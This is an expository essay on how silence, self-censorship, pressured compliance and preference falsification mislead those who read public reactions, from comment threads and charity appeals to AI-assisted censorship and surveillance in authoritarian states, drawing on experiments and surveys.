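The spiral of silence, which the German researcher Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann set out in 1974, is the best-known account of why people with certain views go quiet. AURA Lab's *Spiral of Silence* traces it to a puzzle in the West German election of 1965. The two main parties were level in voting intentions, but expectations about who would win swung sharply. Noelle-Neumann proposed that people fear isolation and therefore watch for signs of which opinions are popular. Those who think they are outnumbered say less. Their opinion then looks rarer than it is, so more of the people who share it fall silent. Some speak up regardless, so the opinion may remain visible.

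People use public comment threads to judge what others think. After the harsher message, an opponent who opens the thread sees three approving comments for every hostile one and may conclude that most people disagree with her, when 62% share her view. In an experiment, Zerback and Fawzi (2016, *Can online exemplars trigger a spiral of silence?*) showed that a fairly small number of online comments can considerably change how much public support people think a policy has. A system that promotes the harsher message because of its comments could therefore lead more opponents to stay silent, making the comments even less representative of public opinion.

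People who feel outnumbered are less willing to speak up, but the difference is usually small. *The "Spiral of Silence" Revisited* (2018), by Matthes, Knoll and von Sikorski, pooled 66 studies with more than 27,000 participants and found a correlation of 0.10 between thinking that others agree and being willing to express a political opinion. If half of a group felt outnumbered and half of the group spoke up, a correlation of that size would mean that 45% of the outnumbered spoke, compared with 55% of the rest. Matthes and colleagues regard this relationship as stronger and more robust than researchers had believed. An earlier meta-analysis of 17 studies, by Glynn, Hayes and Shanahan in 1997, had found a weaker one.

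A gap of that size distorts a comment count only modestly. If an audience were evenly split, and every opponent and no supporter felt outnumbered, 55% of the comments would be favourable. The harsher message in the example needed a gap many times larger.

The correlation also depended on the setting, reaching 0.34 when people talked to family, friends or neighbours about issues that touched their own lives. In the same evenly split group, that would mean 33% of those who felt outnumbered spoke up, compared with 67% of the rest. The overall effect was no weaker online than offline, though one might expect strangers on the internet to inhibit people less than relatives do. There is less evidence for the spiral itself than for its first step. Many studies question people only once, so they can test whether people who feel outnumbered say less, but not whether their silence then spreads to others.

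*Mapping the Spiral of Silence* (Zhao, Yang and Bernstein, 2025), a survey of Reddit users, found a larger gap. It analysed 439 answers from 58 active members of twelve political communities. Participants imagined a discussion in which nobody had yet expressed their view and rated how likely they were to post it. When they did not think most members agreed with them, they said they were unlikely to post it in 72.1% of cases. On average across topics, they were about half as likely to say they would share such views as views they thought were popular.

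The gap was smaller for upvotes, Reddit's anonymous version of a like. Participants said they were likely to upvote 65% of the views they thought were unpopular and 83% of those they thought were popular. A system that counts upvotes may therefore miss fewer dissenters than one that counts comments. However, the sample was small, and people may be bad at predicting their own behaviour.

The same team compared the links posted on r/politics, one of Reddit's largest political communities, with its members' political views. About 74% of the links led to liberal-leaning news sources, but only 59% of the active members surveyed were liberal. Self-silencing may explain part of that difference, and so may the community's rules, which allow links only to approved news outlets.

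### Drafts nobody sees and the few who post

Platforms can observe some silence that other senders cannot. Das and Kramer (2013), in *Self-Censorship on Facebook*, followed 3.9 million British and American users for 17 days in July 2012. Facebook's software recorded when someone typed at least five characters and did not post them within ten minutes, but it did not record the words. In that time, 71% of users abandoned at least one post or comment. They abandoned 33% of the posts they started and 13% of the comments.

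These figures include people who were interrupted by a phone call and people who posted an hour later, and they leave out anyone who decided against posting before typing a word, so they don't measure fear. Das and Kramer cite a diary study in which 18 Facebook users explained why they had held back posts. Some wanted to avoid an argument or giving offence, but others thought the post would bore their friends or found it awkward to write on a phone. Das and Kramer had also expected people with more politically varied friends to abandon more posts, but found that they abandoned fewer.

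A small minority of users writes most political content. Courthouse News reported a Pew Research Center analysis in which 6% of American Twitter users with public accounts wrote 73% of the tweets about national politics. Pew Research Center's *Politics on Twitter* (2022) found that people aged 50 and over wrote 78% of political tweets by US adults, although The Media Leader puts their share of adult users at 24%. In Verasight's *A majority of Americans don't discuss politics on social media* (2025), 8% of adults said they often discussed politics on social media.

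The active minority can also change quickly. Törnberg (2026), in *Shifts in U.S. Social Media Use, 2020–2024*, used two large national surveys to estimate who visited and posted on Facebook and Twitter, now called X. Posting on both fell by nearly half in four years. In 2020, Democratic voters led by about 56 percentage points in posts on Twitter. By 2024, Republican voters had a modest lead, a swing of about 73 points, while the site's users as a whole still leaned slightly Democratic. Many Democrats kept visiting but stopped posting. Anyone who treated posts on X as a sample of its users would have inferred a much larger political shift among them than had occurred.

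People who do post may adjust what they say. For *Silence and Noise* (2026), Wang, Carpenetti and colleagues surveyed 390 American social media users and interviewed 20 of them. Those who thought fewer of their contacts agreed with them were more likely to stay silent, and those who spoke anyway reported larger gaps between their private and public views. One participant wanted to call for a ceasefire in Gaza but posted milder opinions for fear of being called antisemitic.

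Audience pressure can also make people sound more extreme than they are. Another participant had no strong opinion on Black Lives Matter but posted strong support because his friends expected it. The interviewees recognized that this is hard to detect from outside. One said, "If someone is moderating their opinion, I wouldn't really know it". A system that corrected perfectly for silent people would still misjudge these two participants.

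### When silence is only indifference

A sender who has learned to distrust silence may start to treat it as hidden anger, which can be just as wrong. After the harsher message, taking the comments at face value overstates support by 37 points. Counting every silent person as an opponent puts support at 4%, which is 34 points too low.

People often stay silent for reasons other than fear. In the Reddit survey, participants were also unlikely to post roughly half of the views they thought most members shared, and fear of being outnumbered cannot explain that. When Wang and colleagues asked about gaps between private beliefs and public posts, 171 of the 390 respondents reported no gap or no posts. Törnberg found that people who visit Facebook and X without posting about politics tend to be less interested in politics than those who do.

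Fear is still a major reason for silence among a sizeable minority. Pew Research Center's *70% of U.S. social media users never or rarely post or share* reports a September 2020 survey that asked users who rarely or never post about political and social issues why they don't. About a third said a major reason was that others might use their posts against them, and about a third said a major reason was that they did not want to be attacked for their views. Roughly a fifth said they had nothing to add, and a similar share said they paid little attention to such issues. People could choose more than one reason, so these groups overlap.

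The quiet users in that survey were also more moderate. Among Republicans on social media, 83% of moderates and liberals rarely or never posted about these issues, compared with 68% of conservatives. Among Democrats, the figures were 77% for moderates and conservatives and 56% for liberals. If moderates on both sides go quiet at similar rates, the comments may reflect the balance between the sides fairly accurately but exaggerate how strongly people feel. A sender who assumes that silent users are as angry as the commenters would then be wrong about most of them.

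The worked example also places all 1,000 recipients on one side or the other, which leaves out people with no opinion. If 700 of the silent recipients had never thought about the policy, it would make little sense to ask which side they were on. They might form a view later, perhaps in response to the sender's next message.

Mistaking indifference for anger can also lead to bad decisions. A health agency might withdraw useful advice because nobody liked or shared it, and a campaign might give up on supporters who just don't answer texts. Which explanation is likelier depends partly on the circumstances. If critical replies stop after an employer announces a pay cut to staff, fear is a plausible reason, because the employer knows who the critics are and can punish them. Customers have nothing to fear from a shampoo company, so if complaints stop after it changes its advertisement, the likeliest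 explanations are that they like the new version or have stopped paying attention.

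## Compliance without agreement

The sender of a message can misread people who do what it asks as easily as people who don't respond. When someone donates or votes as asked, the sender knows that the request worked but not why, and the reason affects what that person will do next time.

### Three reasons to go along

Suppose a town texts its residents asking them to separate their food waste and saying that inspectors will check the bins. A baker does it because he fears a fine. A student does it because the neighbours she admires do. A nurse does it because the text convinced her that burying food is wasteful. The town's collection records are the same for all three. If the inspections end, the baker will probably stop. The student may stop if she moves to another street. The nurse will probably carry on, and may start composting at her mother's house in a town that didn't text its residents.

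The psychologist Herbert Kelman developed this distinction in the 1950s. In *Interests, Relationships, Identities*, Kelman (2006) summarises the three processes of social influence and predicts when the behaviour produced by each will appear.

| Process | Why the person goes along | When the behaviour appears |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance | To gain a reward or approval, or to avoid punishment or disapproval | When the other party can observe it |
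| Identification | To keep up a relationship that is part of how they see themselves | When they have that relationship in mind |
| Internalization | Because the behaviour fits their own values | When those values are relevant |

Kelman's "compliance" is narrower than the everyday word, which would also cover the student and the nurse.

In an experiment published in 1958, Kelman had Black first-year college students listen to one of four taped interviews about an aspect of the Supreme Court's 1954 ruling on school segregation. The speaker came across as powerful (able to control rewards and punishments), attractive, credible, or none of these. Each student then filled in three questionnaires. The speaker could see the answers to one. The students answered another unobserved but with the speaker in mind, and the last unobserved and without the speaker in mind. As Kelman had predicted, students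 who heard the powerful speaker showed a change of opinion only when the speaker could see their answers. Those who heard the attractive speaker also showed it when they were unobserved but had the speaker in mind, and those who heard the credible speaker showed it on all three questionnaires.

An automated messaging system sends people requests and records who complies, so it usually has data only on how they behave when they know the sender can see what they do.

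Pressure can also raise compliance while producing less agreement. In *Attitude Change as a Function of Response Restriction* (Kelman, 1953), seventh-grade pupils in New Haven heard a short talk arguing that jungle comics were better reading than superhero comics, which most children preferred. They then wrote essays on the question. In some classes, everyone who agreed with the speaker would get a free book, cinema passes and time off lessons. In others, agreeing meant giving up the book for a chance at one of a few passes. With the assured reward, 61 of 76 pupils wrote what the speaker wanted, compared with 49 of 72 with the uncertain one, so a system scored on the essays would have chosen the assured reward. But when the pupils rated comics again about a week after the first ratings, those offered the uncertain reward had moved 4.52 points towards the speaker's view and those offered the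 assured reward only 2.56. That difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, but passed it once Kelman allowed for the different numbers of conforming pupils.

### Obeying and resenting it

Some people turn against a message because it pressures them. In 1966 the psychologist Jack Brehm named this wish to resist "reactance" and argued that it arises when people feel that someone is threatening their freedom to choose. They can restore that freedom by refusing, but the consequences may be too serious. A driver who pays a parking fine within the week may still detest the council. The driver can then resist in other ways, such as complaining, blocking the council's number or refusing its next request.

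Reactance is sometimes strong enough to reduce compliance. *Social Pressure and Voter Turnout* (Gerber, Green and Larimer, 2008) cites earlier work in which telling people not to litter led to more littering than saying nothing, and "don't you dare litter" led to even more. The sender can easily spot the mistake in such cases because the number of people who comply falls, but it is harder to spot when people obey and resent it, because that number rises.

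### Showing neighbours who voted

Gerber and his co-authors did not know which effect would be stronger when they tested a very pushy message before Michigan's primary election in August 2006. They randomly assigned 180,002 households to receive one of four mailings or no mailing; just over half received nothing. Every mailing urged people to do their civic duty and vote. One also told them that researchers would check their turnout in public records. Another listed the household's own voting record, and the most forceful added the neighbours' records and promised an updated chart after the election.

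| Mailing | Turnout |
|---|---|
| None | 29.7% |
| Civic duty only | 31.5% |
| Researchers will check | 32.2% |
| Household's own record | 34.5% |
| Household's and neighbours' records | 37.8% |

The last mailing raised turnout by 8.1 percentage points, more than any mailing in earlier randomized experiments. It cost $1.93 per extra vote, while door-to-door canvassing typically costs about $20. Software that learned from turnout would soon send this mailing to almost everyone. But many recipients called the number printed on it and demanded to be taken off the list, and those calls would not appear in the turnout data.

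Gerber and colleagues also checked whether the threat of exposure weakened people's own sense of duty. In a simplified form of their model, a person votes if

duty + π × (α + β × duty) > cost

Here "duty" is the satisfaction of doing one's duty, π is the perceived chance that others will find out whether the person voted, and α is how much the person cares about that. If β is negative, exposure undermines the sense of duty. Economists call this crowding out, because outside pressure displaces a motive that people already had. The team used how many of five earlier elections people had voted in as a rough measure of their sense of duty. The mailings had about the same effect on regular and occasional voters, which suggests that β was close to zero.

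This is good evidence against widespread crowding out in that election, but 8.1 points is a net figure. Turnout would rise by eight points if the mailing brought eight people in every hundred to the polls and angered nobody, or if it brought ten and angered two others into staying at home. The records show who voted but not for whom. If a candidate sent such a mailing, a supporter might turn out and vote for the opponent in protest, and the software would count that as a success. The Michigan experiment could not test this, because its mailings did not back a candidate.

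The effect on later elections is less clear. Early results from November 2006 suggested that it lasted. According to J-PAL, a research network that runs and summarizes policy experiments, it later faded, perhaps partly because interest in the 2008 presidential contest overshadowed it. Kelman's account would predict this fading among people who voted only because their neighbours might find out, but the effect would also fade if people had formed a habit of voting and then lost it.

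### Giving to get rid of the fundraiser

Turnout data cannot show how many people would have preferred to avoid the pressure. DellaVigna, List and Malmendier (2012) measured this in *Testing for Altruism and Social Pressure in Charitable Giving* by giving people a chance to avoid the fundraiser. In 2008 their fundraisers visited 7,668 households near Chicago for either a respected local children's hospital or an out-of-state charity that few residents knew. Some households got no warning. Others found a flyer on the door the day before with the hour of the visit, and some of these flyers included a "do not disturb" box to tick.

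The share of people who opened the door fell from 41% by about a tenth with the plain flyer and by nearly a quarter with the flyer that had the box. If people gave because they liked giving, the flyer should have raised that share. The plain flyer did not reduce giving, but the one with the box cut the share of households that gave by 28% from a base of 7% for the hospital, and by 40% from a base of 5% for the unfamiliar charity. Almost all of the drop was in gifts of $10 or less. People who wanted to help but disliked callers could have given by post or online, but only one household did.

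The percentages are imprecise because the AEA RCT Registry's *The Impact of Social Pressure on Charitable Giving in the United States* lists only 1,070 households in the group with the box. Large gifts rose slightly, though not significantly, whereas they should have fallen too if the flyer had made the charity look less worthy.

From these results and a related experiment with paid surveys, DellaVigna and colleagues estimated that refusing the hospital's fundraiser in person felt as bad as losing about $3.75. They also estimated that half of all donors would rather have avoided the visit. A charity that counted every donor as a supporter would therefore have been wrong about half of them. According to Oxford University Press (2012), the researchers expected similar results from other high-pressure methods, such as telephone drives and charity auctions, but thought their findings would explain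 less about letters, which are easier to ignore.

### What a reminder costs

Automated messages are also easy to ignore, but they are cheap enough to send repeatedly. Suppose a charity emails a reminder to a random half of its list. Compared with the other half, the reminded half makes 50 more gifts of $20, but 100 more people leave the list, each of whom would have given $15 later. The reminder raises $1,000 and loses $1,500 in later gifts.

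| | People | Amount each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra gifts now | 50 | $20 | +$1,000 |
| Later gifts lost | 100 | $15 | −$1,500 |
| Net result | | | −$500 |

The dashboard shows a gain of $1,000 because the charity cannot record gifts that people never make, but the charity has actually lost $500. With these numbers, the reminder makes money only if the people who leave would have given less than $10 each, and the charity can't learn from the campaign's results how much they would have given.

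An experiment with the Danish charity DanChurchAid shows that the pattern is realistic (Damgaard and Gravert, 2018, *The hidden costs of nudging*). According to their 2016 working paper, the charity emailed 17,391 past donors in 2013 to ask for a gift. A week later, it sent a reminder to a random half, excluding anyone who had already given or unsubscribed.

| | No reminder | Reminder |
|---|---|---|
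| People in group | 8,692 | 8,699 |
| Gave | 30 | 46 |
| Unsubscribed | 186 | 318 |

The reminder brought 16 more donors and led 132 more people to unsubscribe, or about eight for each extra donor. The evidence for the rise in unsubscribes is strong, while the increase in donors could more easily be chance (p = 0.066). Part of the rise in unsubscribes comes from sending a second email with a second unsubscribe link, and some of these people might have left after the next appeal anyway.

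A second experiment in 2015 suggests that people who unsubscribed were trying to avoid future requests. Damgaard and Gravert sent an appeal to about 43,500 past donors and told a random third that they would get only one email in the next three months. In that group 44 people unsubscribed, compared with 71 in a group of the same size that expected the usual monthly emails. Almost the same number of people donated in both groups. Some of those who unsubscribed after a later appeal wrote comments along the lines of "I give when I can, but not when you ask", which sounds much like reactance.

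It is less clear whether the charity lost money. In the first experiment, the reminder raised about 3,700 extra kroner, or 28 kroner for each extra person who left. Damgaard and Gravert estimated that leaving reduced a person's giving by 0.62 kroner a month. At that rate, ignoring interest, the losses would take almost four years to cancel the gain. But neither the extra money nor the monthly loss was statistically distinguishable from zero, so the reminder may have made or lost money overall.

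In their 2016 paper, Gravert and Damgaard estimated that a regular appeal brought the charity a net benefit of about 1 krone ($0.18) per person contacted. In the published version, they warn that the effect on the charity may be negative, and in another version they explain that it depends on how heavily the charity discounts the future. A campaign manager judged on this quarter's income discounts the future almost completely, and so does software that learns from gifts made within ten days of each email.

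The share of people who unsubscribed also fell, from 2.9% in the first experiment to 0.4% in the second. Damgaard and Gravert suggest that people who disliked newsletters may have left during the first experiment, because its emails were among the earliest these donors had received. If so, the drop would not mean that donors had come to accept the emails, as a manager might assume. The same process could produce the low unsubscribe rate that Subtext cites as evidence of a receptive audience.

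### Paying to make it stop

Most people who dislike a message neither leave nor complain. Researchers can find out what they think by asking them to choose between the messages and money. Allcott and Kessler (2019), in *The Welfare Effects of Nudges*, did this with home energy reports, letters that compare a household's energy use with that of its neighbours. The setting was a utility in New York state with about 20,000 eligible households, according to J-PAL's *The Welfare Effects of Behavioral Energy Conservation in the United States*.

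After sending introductory reports, Allcott and Kessler gave people a list of choices, each between more reports with one sum of money and no more reports with a different sum. One of the choices in such a test is actually carried out, so people do best by answering honestly. Someone who gives up money to stop the reports shows a dislike that an electricity meter cannot measure. Two households might cut their electricity use by the same amount even if one would pay to keep the reports and the other would pay to stop them.

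The reports did more good than harm overall, but Allcott and Kessler found that the usual evaluations could overstate their benefits by $620 million because they ignore burdens on recipients, such as the time spent adjusting thermostats and the guilt of a bad comparison. They calculated that sending the reports only to well-chosen households would double the gains, but a utility that looked only at energy savings would have no reason to leave anyone out.

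### When enforcement replaces willingness

The Michigan experiment found little sign of crowding out, but surveys during the COVID-19 pandemic suggest that it can happen when people care about making the choice themselves. Towards the end of Germany's first lockdown, a substantial share of 4,799 survey respondents said they would support protective measures more if these were voluntary than if the state enforced them. Few objected to enforced mask-wearing, but many objected to enforced vaccination and enforced use of a contact-tracing app. When researchers questioned a panel of Germans again during the second wave, opposition to compulsory vaccination had grown. Support for voluntary vaccination was higher than for compulsory vaccination and had not fallen.

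Suppose a town wants 80 of every 100 residents vaccinated and 70 are willing. It needs to persuade or compel ten more. If a legal requirement turns 20 of the willing against the vaccine, the town must compel 30. The health department records 80 vaccinations either way, but with the requirement, 30 people are vaccinated against their will instead of at most ten. Those people may be harder to persuade the next time the town needs their cooperation.

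These surveys asked about hypothetical rules, and a person who opposes a requirement may still obey it without lasting resentment. The damage is also not inevitable. Schmelz and Bowles (2022), in *Opposition to voluntary and mandated COVID-19 vaccination as a dynamic process*, found that the beliefs behind such opposition can change, and concluded that well-designed persuasion and enforcement work together. But a government that counts only vaccinations cannot tell whether its persuasion is working, because the requirement also raises that number.

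### Can acting change belief?

There is still a good argument for using compliance as a measure. Sometimes behaviour is the whole aim, and even when it isn't, people may come to believe in what they do. According to the psychologist Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, people feel uncomfortable when their actions conflict with their beliefs, and since they can't undo the action, they may change the belief.

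In a 1959 experiment, Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith had students do very dull tasks and then paid them either $1 or $20 to tell the next participant that the tasks were enjoyable. Students paid $1 later rated the tasks as more enjoyable than those paid $20 did. On Festinger's account, $20 was reason enough to lie, while students paid $1 had to find another reason and persuaded themselves that the tasks had not been so bad. The experiment gives only limited support to the claim that compliance with automated persuasion leads to agreement. If Festinger is right, acting changes belief most when the pressure is barely enough to produce the act, and a system that selects for compliance will tend to favour messages that press harder.

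Recent evidence is mixed. In a replication led by David Vaidis and Willem Sleegers (2024), 39 laboratories asked almost 4,900 people to write an essay. Some argued against their own views, either on instruction or after a reminder that they were free to refuse, and others wrote about a neutral topic. Contrary to dissonance theory, the reminder made no significant difference to people's attitudes afterwards. But those who had argued against their own views ended up more favourable to the position they had defended than those who had written the neutral essay. Writing out arguments may therefore shift opinion, even if dissonance is not the cause. Tapping a donation button involves much less thought, so it may not have the same effect.

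If people who complied hold friendlier views, a sender still can't tell whether complying changed their minds. In each group in Kelman's 1953 study, pupils who wrote the essay the speaker wanted changed their attitudes more than pupils who didn't. Kelman could not tell whether writing the essay had changed their minds or whether the more persuadable pupils had been more willing to write it.

### Where compliance is a fair measure

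The defender's other point, that behaviour may be the whole aim, is stronger. If a flood is coming and a text message persuades a family to leave a valley, it makes no difference that night whether they agreed with the forecast or feared a fine. The authorities want the valley empty, and they can check that it is. A patient's HIV test result is the same whether they took the test willingly or reluctantly. Turnout is a fair measure for a group that only wants more people to vote, provided the group also counts the people who demand to be left alone.

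The measure becomes less reliable when the sender needs the same people again. The family may ignore the next flood warning if this one was a false alarm worded in a bullying way. A charity depends on repeat gifts, and a health agency may need people to come back for boosters. In these cases, the sender must track how many people leave and how people behave later, as well as their first response, ideally by comparing them with a holdout group kept for many months.

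Compliance is a poor guide to what people think. Some of the tenants signed the landlord's form because they worried about being put on a list, so their signatures did not show what they thought of the renovation. Obedience reveals even less under a dictatorship, where refusal can mean prison.

Kelman's test for telling obedience from conviction was to stop watching and see what people did. An automated system that sends a reminder every week never runs that test. If the baker in the first example got a weekly text about inspections, he might separate his food waste for years, and the town's records would show a lasting change of habit even if he was only obeying.

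## Governments that read a fearful public

The revolutions of 1989 in Eastern Europe surprised both the rulers who lost power and many of the protesters. The economist Timur Kuran attributed this to preference falsification, meaning that many people disliked their governments but pretended in public to support them. Because these people looked like supporters even to each other, the governments seemed much stronger than they were.

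Kuran (1989) had already used the idea in *Sparks and Prairie Fires* to explain why the French, Russian and Iranian revolutions surprised the world. In an interview with Yascha Mounk, Kuran recalls that Lenin, who had spent more time than almost anyone looking for signs of revolution, told an audience weeks before the February Revolution of 1917 that he would never see the great revolution.

### How one protester becomes six

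In Kuran's model, each person has a threshold, the size the visible opposition must reach before that person joins it. Fear raises the threshold, and dislike of the government lowers it, because hiding a strong opinion is unpleasant. A growing crowd makes joining safer, since the police can't arrest everyone.

Suppose six neighbours all dislike their government. The table shows how many people must already be protesting before each of them will join.

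| Person | Monday | Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0 | 0 |
| Ben | 2 | 1 |
| Clara | 2 | 2 |
| David | 3 | 3 |
| Eva | 4 | 4 |
| Felix | 5 | 5 |

On Monday, Anna protests alone. That night the police beat Ben's brother, and Ben decides he is willing to protest with just one other person. On Tuesday he joins Anna. Clara is willing to join two protesters, David three, Eva four and Felix five, so each of them joins in turn. The protest has grown from one person to six, although only Ben thinks differently than he did on Monday.

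If one of a town's six residents protested on Monday and the other five disliked the government but were afraid to join, software that counted protesters would report one unhappy resident in six. It would report the same for a town where the other five liked the government. If the police then turned one of those five against the government, that second town would have only two protesters on Tuesday.

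Even a ruler who could read minds might get the forecast wrong. If Clara needed to see three protesters before joining instead of two, the crowd would stop at two after Ben joined, and everyone else would stay home, even though the town was just as unhappy. The ruler would have to know how many protesters each person needs to see before joining, and people may not know this about themselves until a protest starts.

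The model's weakness is that it can explain almost any outcome afterwards, because nobody observes thresholds directly and one can always find a set that fits what happened. Eastern Europeans also had a more obvious reason to lose their fear in 1989. Moscow had signalled that it would no longer send troops to rescue allied governments, which made protest safer for everyone at once. A ruler could have known exactly how unpopular he was and still have misjudged what people would do about it. But researchers can test Kuran's claim that people hide their opposition, and some have done so with indirect survey questions about support for Vladimir Putin.

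### The ruler's trade-off

A dictator wants to know how many opponents there are and to stop them from finding one another. In *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be*, Farrell (2023) explains why these aims conflict. If the government punishes critics, other people stop saying what they think, and the government has little warning when discontent grows.

Governments lose more information about public opinion when fear stops people from writing than when censors delete what they wrote. In September 2025, microphones at a Beijing parade picked up Xi Jinping and Putin discussing organ transplants and living to 150. *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law, 2026) describes a user of WeChat, China's main messaging app, who sent a colleague a joke about Xi and immortality. The joke stayed on the sender's desktop but vanished from his phone, and the colleague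 never received it. Someone at WeChat could still have counted that joke because it passed through the app's system, but would have no record of a joke he decided not to type.

Some people expected AI to remove the conflict. The historian Yuval Noah Harari argued in 2018 that machine learning could turn the central control of information from the main handicap of twentieth-century dictatorships into an advantage. Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace replied in *Foreign Affairs* in 2022 that officials manipulate statistics that affect their careers, and that software trained on those statistics will reproduce the errors. They expected the errors to last longer in dictatorships, where fewer people can openly point them out. Farrell later described these arguments as claims about what was plausible, and welcomed a study that had tested a similar one.

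### What happened to censorship software

The study is by Eddie Yang, a political scientist now at Purdue University. According to Farrell, Yang took 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to Twitter, and scored them with a model that a Chinese social media company had built to judge political sensitivity. This let him approximate real censors' methods.

Yang's *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* reports that censorship software became less accurate as repression increased, especially during political crises. The abstract of an earlier version, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), attributes the larger drop in accuracy during crises to people revealing their true preferences.

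Yang attributes this to a shortage of useful examples. A program learns to recognise calls for strikes from earlier ones, so it has little to learn from if people have been too frightened to write any. When a crisis comes, thousands of people write things they had never dared to write. Yang calls this the "authoritarian data problem", which is also the title of an essay by Yang and Roberts (2023) on how data from dictatorships and democracies affect each other's AI.

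People who join an uprising may not be revealing their "true preferences". In the example of the six neighbours, everyone who joined the crowd disliked the government, but in a real uprising some people may join because they have come to fear the crowd more than the police. Posts written during a crisis may therefore be more honest on average but still include a new kind of falsification, by people who want to be on the winning side.

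Collecting more Weibo posts barely improved the software. According to Farrell, adding Chinese-language posts from Twitter, where the government couldn't censor them, helped considerably because they included things that people in China were afraid to write. Law is more doubtful. People on Weibo use puns and coded phrases that rarely appear on Western platforms, and Law cites simulations in which foreign data did not make up for the bias in domestic data. Both accounts could be right, since foreign posts might improve a program without making it as accurate as honest domestic posts would. Law advises Chinese dissidents abroad to write plainly, so that the censors can't collect their code words.

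Current language models are trained on a great deal of uncensored text from many countries, so they may detect criticism that a program trained only on Weibo would miss. But their Chinese training text also includes a lot of government writing. Waight and colleagues (2026) searched almost 190 million Chinese-language documents in an open collection of training text and found that 1.64% closely matched state-coordinated news or material from a party study app. The share was far higher among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions. The team then gave GPT-3.5, now an old model, the same political questions in Chinese and in English. Human judges, who didn't know which answer was which, chose the Chinese answer as more favourable to China's government about 75% of the time. On questions about other subjects, they chose it about half the time. A ministry that used such a model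 to estimate the opinions of citizens who stay silent might therefore get the opinions printed in state newspapers instead.

Yang tested software that recognises posts a censor would remove, so applying the result to software that sends persuasive messages is an inference. Censorship software has to recognise hostile posts, while a persuasion system has to estimate how many people are hostile, including those who write nothing, which is probably harder. The system may only need to determine which of two messages people dislike less, which is easier. But even that comparison fails if one message silences more critics than the other, as the message mocking a policy's opponents did.

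### The calibration dilemma

Governments also use AI to search for individual opponents. The software gives each person a risk score, and someone has to choose the score at which the police act. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) calls this choice the autocrat's calibration dilemma. A low cut-off catches more opponents but also flags innocent people, who may turn against the government, while a high one misses more opponents.

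In one hypothetical example, ten people in a population of a million are real threats to the government. With a low cut-off, the program catches 99% of the threats and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. With a high cut-off, it catches half of the threats and wrongly flags one innocent person in 10,000.

| | Low cut-off | High cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Threats caught, out of 10 | about 10 | 5 |
| Innocent people flagged | about 10,000 | about 100 |

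Only about one flagged person in a thousand is a threat with the low cut-off, compared with about one in 21 with the high cut-off. However, the high cut-off misses half of the threats.

Anastasopoulos and Lian overstate the case when they say that no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic. A program that wrongly flagged one person in a million would flag about one innocent person here. Their stronger argument is that such accuracy would not last, because people learn which words, routes and contacts attract attention and avoid them. The program then has to learn new signs from people who are trying to hide them.

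A persuasion system usually measures the average mood rather than looking for ten people in a million, so the arithmetic of rare events affects it less than how people react to a search for opponents. If the police question 10,000 innocent people, their friends and relatives will hear about it, and many will become careful about what they post, which can spoil the data on the wider population.

### Health codes and blank paper

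China's pandemic controls show how a government can damage its own measurements. A phone app gave people a green, yellow or red health code, which could determine whether they were allowed to travel or leave home. In 2022, customers of several rural banks in Henan province wanted to protest because they couldn't withdraw their money. Local officials reportedly turned their codes red to keep them from travelling. Anyone who used red codes to track the virus would then have counted these customers too.

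In October of that year, banners attacking the "dictator" appeared on a bridge in Beijing. In November, people in several cities protested against lockdowns by holding up blank sheets of paper. People understood what the sheets meant, but a program searching for forbidden words would have found none. PRIO's *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* notes that the anti-lockdown movement had grown for months despite extensive online censorship and surveillance. On 7 December, the government announced its broadest relaxation of the rules since the pandemic began. It also detained or pressured some protesters. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this pattern of tightening and sudden loosening "threshold whiplash".

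China's government, despite having some of the world's most extensive monitoring, could not prevent open protest in several cities at once. Its leaders may have misread the public, or they may have known about the anger and expected to contain it. The strained economy also gave them a reason to change the policy with or without protests.

Law takes the blank sheets as evidence that AI cannot censor ideas it has never read. That may be true on the first day. Once officials know what a blank sheet means, they can tell a program to look for photographs of people holding one. The delay helped the protesters, who needed it to last only until others had seen the crowd.

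### China's opinion-monitoring industry

An industry in China measures online opinion for paying clients. AI Now Institute's *(Un)Seeing China through Platform Trace Data* describes how the industry gathers public content from Weibo, WeChat and Douban, a site for film and music reviews. Traders also sell platform data privately and on the black market. The institute warns that such data, taken at face value, can give a skewed and incomplete picture of life in China.

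One reason governments misread public reaction is that censors have often screened the posts first. ChinaFile's *II. Service-Level Censorship* cites a count of more than 1.7 million job advertisements for censorship work between 2015 and 2022. Most came from social media and news companies, but some came from shopping malls. More than 3,000 firms exist only to supply censorship workers to others. According to Law, AI now does much of the initial sorting, while people decide the ambiguous cases.

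Imagine that 300 of 1,000 posts about a new tax are hostile, and that censors remove 200 of the hostile ones. A monitoring firm that collects the remaining 800 posts will report that 12.5% are hostile. The platform can still see the deleted posts, so it can tell that the figure was 30%. Neither knows how many people thought about complaining and decided against it.

Governments also add posts of their own. *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI* (Yang, 2024) describes bots and paid commentators who repeat official arguments while posing as ordinary users. Monitoring firms may count these posts as public opinion.

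Local officials can change the figures again before they reach Beijing. The central government evaluates these officials on whether they keep their areas stable, so they have strong reasons to head off petitions and "mass incidents", the official term for protests and other group unrest. According to Anastasopoulos and Lian, they may suppress alerts when Beijing demands stability and exaggerate threats when it demands vigilance. A drop in reported threats may therefore reflect suppressed alerts rather than less unrest. Companies that sell surveillance software may also overstate its reliability.

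Officials elsewhere massage data too. Liu and boyd (2026), in *The State's Politics of "Fake Data"*, draw on fieldwork in a Chinese street-level government office and at the US Census Bureau. They argue that data that look fake can be useful to an institution, and describe how staff in both places balance accuracy against what their organisation needs. Farrell and his co-authors stress that democracies differ because a journalist or an opposition party can say in public that the numbers are wrong.

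### Propaganda that nobody believes

A government may not need its propaganda to convince anyone, even if the public's reactions are too hard to read for it to know whether it does. Suppose a hospital orders its 300 staff to repost a minister's speech. One nurse finds the speech absurd and thinks less of the minister. But when she sees that all her colleagues have reposted it, she concludes that the government can make anybody do anything, and she stays home from a protest about pay that she had been thinking of joining.

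The political scientist Haifeng Huang has called this "propaganda as signaling". The speech signals the government's power, and it can deter the nurse from protesting even as it lowers her opinion of the government. A dashboard would show 300 reposts and no complaints, so an automated system rewarded for those numbers would order more speeches.

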